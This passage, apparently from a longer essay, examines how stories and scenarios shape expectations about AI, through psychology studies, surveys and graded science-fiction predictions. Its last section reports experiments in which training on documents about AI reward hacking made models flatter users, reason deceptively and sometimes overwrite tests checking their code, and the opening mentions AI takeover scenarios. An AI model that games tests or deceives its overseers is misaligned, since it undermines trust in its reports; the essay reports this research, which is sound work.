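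The conjunction rule makes a detailed story unlikely, but its ending may be much more likely, because it could come about in many other ways. If there were ten independent routes to an AI takeover and each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. An AI called Consensus-1 is extremely unlikely to release a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, as happens in *AI 2027*, but we can infer very little from this about the risk of extinction.

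Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make people overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed through a string of likely steps, relative to the chance that it will fail in one of many unlikely ways. This is a good reason to be wary of the ten-year deal in *AI 2040*. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but consider them highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability.

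### Picturing President Carter

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict a major bowl invitation, although the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Asking people to explain the event as well made no further difference, which suggests that imagining it was enough.

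The effect can extend to behaviour. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier study in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. If so, trying to picture an event that is hard to imagine should make it seem less likely, which is the effect that "or Lower" refers to in the chapter's title.

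If this carries over to AI, stories will distort people's expectations in both directions. People may overrate the threat of a robot with a gun, which is easy to imagine and which audiences have been imagining for decades, and underrate the slow bondage that Butler's professor feared, which is much harder to picture. But students who spend a few minutes imagining an election are not much like people who have watched robot films all their lives, and researchers have studied the films separately.

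### Killer robots

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using Hollywood to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the experiment in Good Authority, a political science website. They varied whether people read the phrase "killer robots" and asked everyone which of several popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half were asked this before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and half afterwards.

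Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their opinion in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans' fear comes mostly from the weapons themselves, not from the campaigners' language.

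The experiment is good evidence that campaigners gain little from the phrase, but weaker evidence that films don't matter. With about 500 people in each half, it could easily have missed a shift of five percentage points. Nearly every American adult has already come across a killer robot in a film, so the experiment could measure only the effect of one more reminder. The difference between heavy viewers and everyone else doesn't settle whether films matter either, because people who dislike military robots may also enjoy films in which such robots are the villains.

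Other experiments found that fiction can change political attitudes, though not always as expected. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reported three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but didn't lower their trust in politics. Frightening people about AI may not get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while human extinction had the least in every demographic group.

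### What the British had heard about AI

Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and weighted the answers to match the population. People who had heard of AI read one sentence about each of Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears. For uprising, for example, they read that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us.

| Idea | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
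|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Most people who had a strong feeling about gratification and dominance were concerned, even though both are meant to be hopes. The British were thus gloomier than the pairs of hopes and fears suggest. In a later poll in the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, more people also saw AI as a risk to the economy (39 per cent) than as an opportunity (20 per cent).

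The four ideas that most people had heard of were also the four that most people thought likely. This is consistent with hearing about a future making it seem more probable, but the survey can't show that it does, because journalists also write more about developments that are really on the way, such as the automation of jobs. The sentence describing obsolescence also mistakenly mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, so it overlapped with alienation.

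When asked in the survey to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 people who answered mentioned robots, probably in part because of films. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, though people can absorb an idea from a film and forget where they got it. Six of the 14 named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps helped by its title, and two named *The Terminator*.

### Putting people in the future

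People answering a survey about the future have to imagine it. In *The science fiction science method* (Nature, 2025), Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon propose putting people in a simulation of that future and recording what they do. Researchers would randomly assign participants to versions that differ in one respect, as in any other experiment. A novelist can also change one thing about the world, but has to invent how people react.

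The simplest simulation is a written description. More elaborate ones use pictures, mock apps or virtual reality. In one experiment, people took orders from a robot boss while a hidden experimenter, watching through cameras, controlled its decisions. The most elaborate simulations are purpose-built habitats where volunteers live as if they were on Mars. Respondents read about Karnofsky's utopias and Nozick's experience machine in written descriptions, the least realistic kind of simulation. People fill the gaps in such descriptions themselves, sometimes with science fiction they already know.

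Rahwan and colleagues' main example is their own research on self-driving cars, which they began publishing in 2016. People said that a car facing an unavoidable crash should save as many lives as possible, but they preferred to buy one that put its passengers first. An online version, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. This work influenced policy before the cars were common, but the finding about buyers was still untested in 2025 because nobody could buy a fully autonomous car.

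In another series of experiments, people played games in which they and a machine could both gain by cooperating. They cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. Stories about takeover are usually about how machines will treat us, and seldom raise the possibility that we may exploit them.

Rahwan and colleagues admit that the method faces serious threats to its validity:

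- People today may not behave like the people who will use the technology. They are bad at predicting their own feelings even in familiar situations.
- The real technology may turn out differently. Twenty years ago, researchers asked how people felt about boosting their minds with nanotechnology, which has not developed in that direction.
- Society may change in the meantime. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

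Better simulations help mainly with the first threat. To limit the other two, Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that are nearly ready and have moderate effects that appear quickly. They cite mind uploading and the end of ageing as bad topics. A laboratory experiment can't show people how they would feel after living for three hundred years. The method is therefore least useful for most of the futures that novelists have written about, though it could test parts of them, such as whether people will overrule an AI adviser that has usually been right.

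### Three novelists as forecasters

The simplest way to test a forecaster is to wait and see whether the predictions come true. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes how the research group Arb graded predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the most famous science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose them for their fame as fiction writers so that nobody could say he had picked people known for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their essays, books and interviews. The figures below cover predictions for at least thirty years ahead.

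| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Right, leaving out unclear cases | Right on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books. He also expected land vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that people would be able to do business from Tahiti as easily as from London, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

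Karnofsky concludes that Asimov's predictions were impressive, Heinlein's were bad, and Clarke's were somewhere in between. He thinks even these casual guesses did well enough to support his view that it is worth trying to forecast how AI will change the world. But it is hard to say what counts as well enough, because getting half right is excellent for surprising predictions and poor for obvious ones, and the graders had to judge long afterwards how surprising each prediction had been. They also had to guess the dates of most predictions.

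Some of the marks are debatable too. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and a reader of Karnofsky's post objected to Arb marking this as wrong. The first astronaut went up twelve years later, so the reader has a point, unless Heinlein meant travel for ordinary passengers.

The programmer Dan Luu graded a different group, taken from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and argued in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* that their record was quite bad. Luu put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent. An assessment that Karnofsky cites found that about half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were true or nearly true, though his predictions for 2019 did much worse. Two careful graders can differ this much about one man, so the choice of predictions and the strictness of the marking must matter a lot.

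Arb deliberately left out fiction, because a character's world is not a prediction, so these results don't measure how accurate novels are. They show that people who think about the future for a living can make some good guesses when they are trying to be right, which is usually not their aim in a story. Scientific American's more practical lesson from Asimov's 1964 predictions was that almost every technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine.

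### Which story came closest

In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (5 November 2026), the writer James Yu graded the stories. Yu listed fifteen features of how AI actually developed, such as learning from huge amounts of text, being good at some tasks and oddly bad at others, and reaching people through companies' products. He scored each story on every feature and grouped the scores into three categories, each marked out of ten.

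| Story | How people build AI | What it can do | How people use it | Overall, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 65 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 62 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 |
| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 61 |
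| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 60 |

Chiang's characters spend years teaching digital creatures by rewarding and correcting them. Then the company that sells the creatures fails, and their owners struggle to pay to move them to a new platform. Yu thinks this is the closest any story came to the work of teaching, maintaining and selling AI. But the story doesn't include the method that succeeded, training one enormous model on a huge amount of text.

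Heinlein's high ranking is surprising, given how badly his essays did. In the novel, a computer called Mike can run a lunar colony but can't tell whether a joke is funny, so two people sort jokes for him until he works out the rule. Developers now train models on human ratings in much the same way. Heinlein apparently described AI better when he needed an interesting character than he described the future when he tried to predict it.

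One person scored the stories, and small choices affect the ranking. The totals fit a formula that gives 40 per cent of the weight to how people build AI, 35 per cent to what it can do and 25 per cent to how they use it. If the categories counted equally, *Avogadro Corp* would overtake three of the four stories above it. Liu's story also had an advantage because language models already existed by 2020.

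Choosing the best matches afterwards makes fiction look more accurate than it was, because among thousands of stories about AI, a few will resemble what happened even if their writers were guessing. Kokotajlo and his colleagues took a harder test with *AI 2027* by publishing dated predictions and grading them later. Still, the gaps in Yu's table are informative. The five leading stories came closest on how people would teach and sell AI, but all five scored nothing for AI making research discoveries, one of the most important things it would do. Yu also found no story from before 2017 in which chatbots gave way within a few years to agents that prove new mathematical results.

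### Stories that AI learns from

Stories about AI might affect AI, as Amodei fears, because language models learn from them, whereas a made-up story about an invasion of Poland could not make a real invasion more likely.

Anthropic tested a version of this idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers had AI write two sets of documents, one describing a world where Claude often reward hacks and the other a world where it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but didn't demonstrate it. After further training on the first set, models flattered users more, showed more deceptive reasoning, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that were checking their code. The training that companies normally use to make models helpful and harmless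 removed the worst of these effects, but some milder ones remained.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the first stage of training, when a model learns from general text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on different amounts of text about AIs behaving badly or well, then tested how often the models chose misaligned actions over aligned ones. Extra documents about misaligned AI raised that rate, and extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered it from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

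The experiments show that descriptions of AI can change how a model behaves, at least in tests. They don't show how much *The Terminator* has contributed, because both experiments used many documents written for the purpose, and a film's plot is a tiny part of a model's training data. The models in the second experiment were also far smaller than the leading ones, and choosing an action in a test is easier than sticking to it in a long task. But the second experiment suggests that developers can take a fairly easy precaution by adding many more accounts of AI behaving well to the training data, without novelists having to stop writing about AI that behaves badly.
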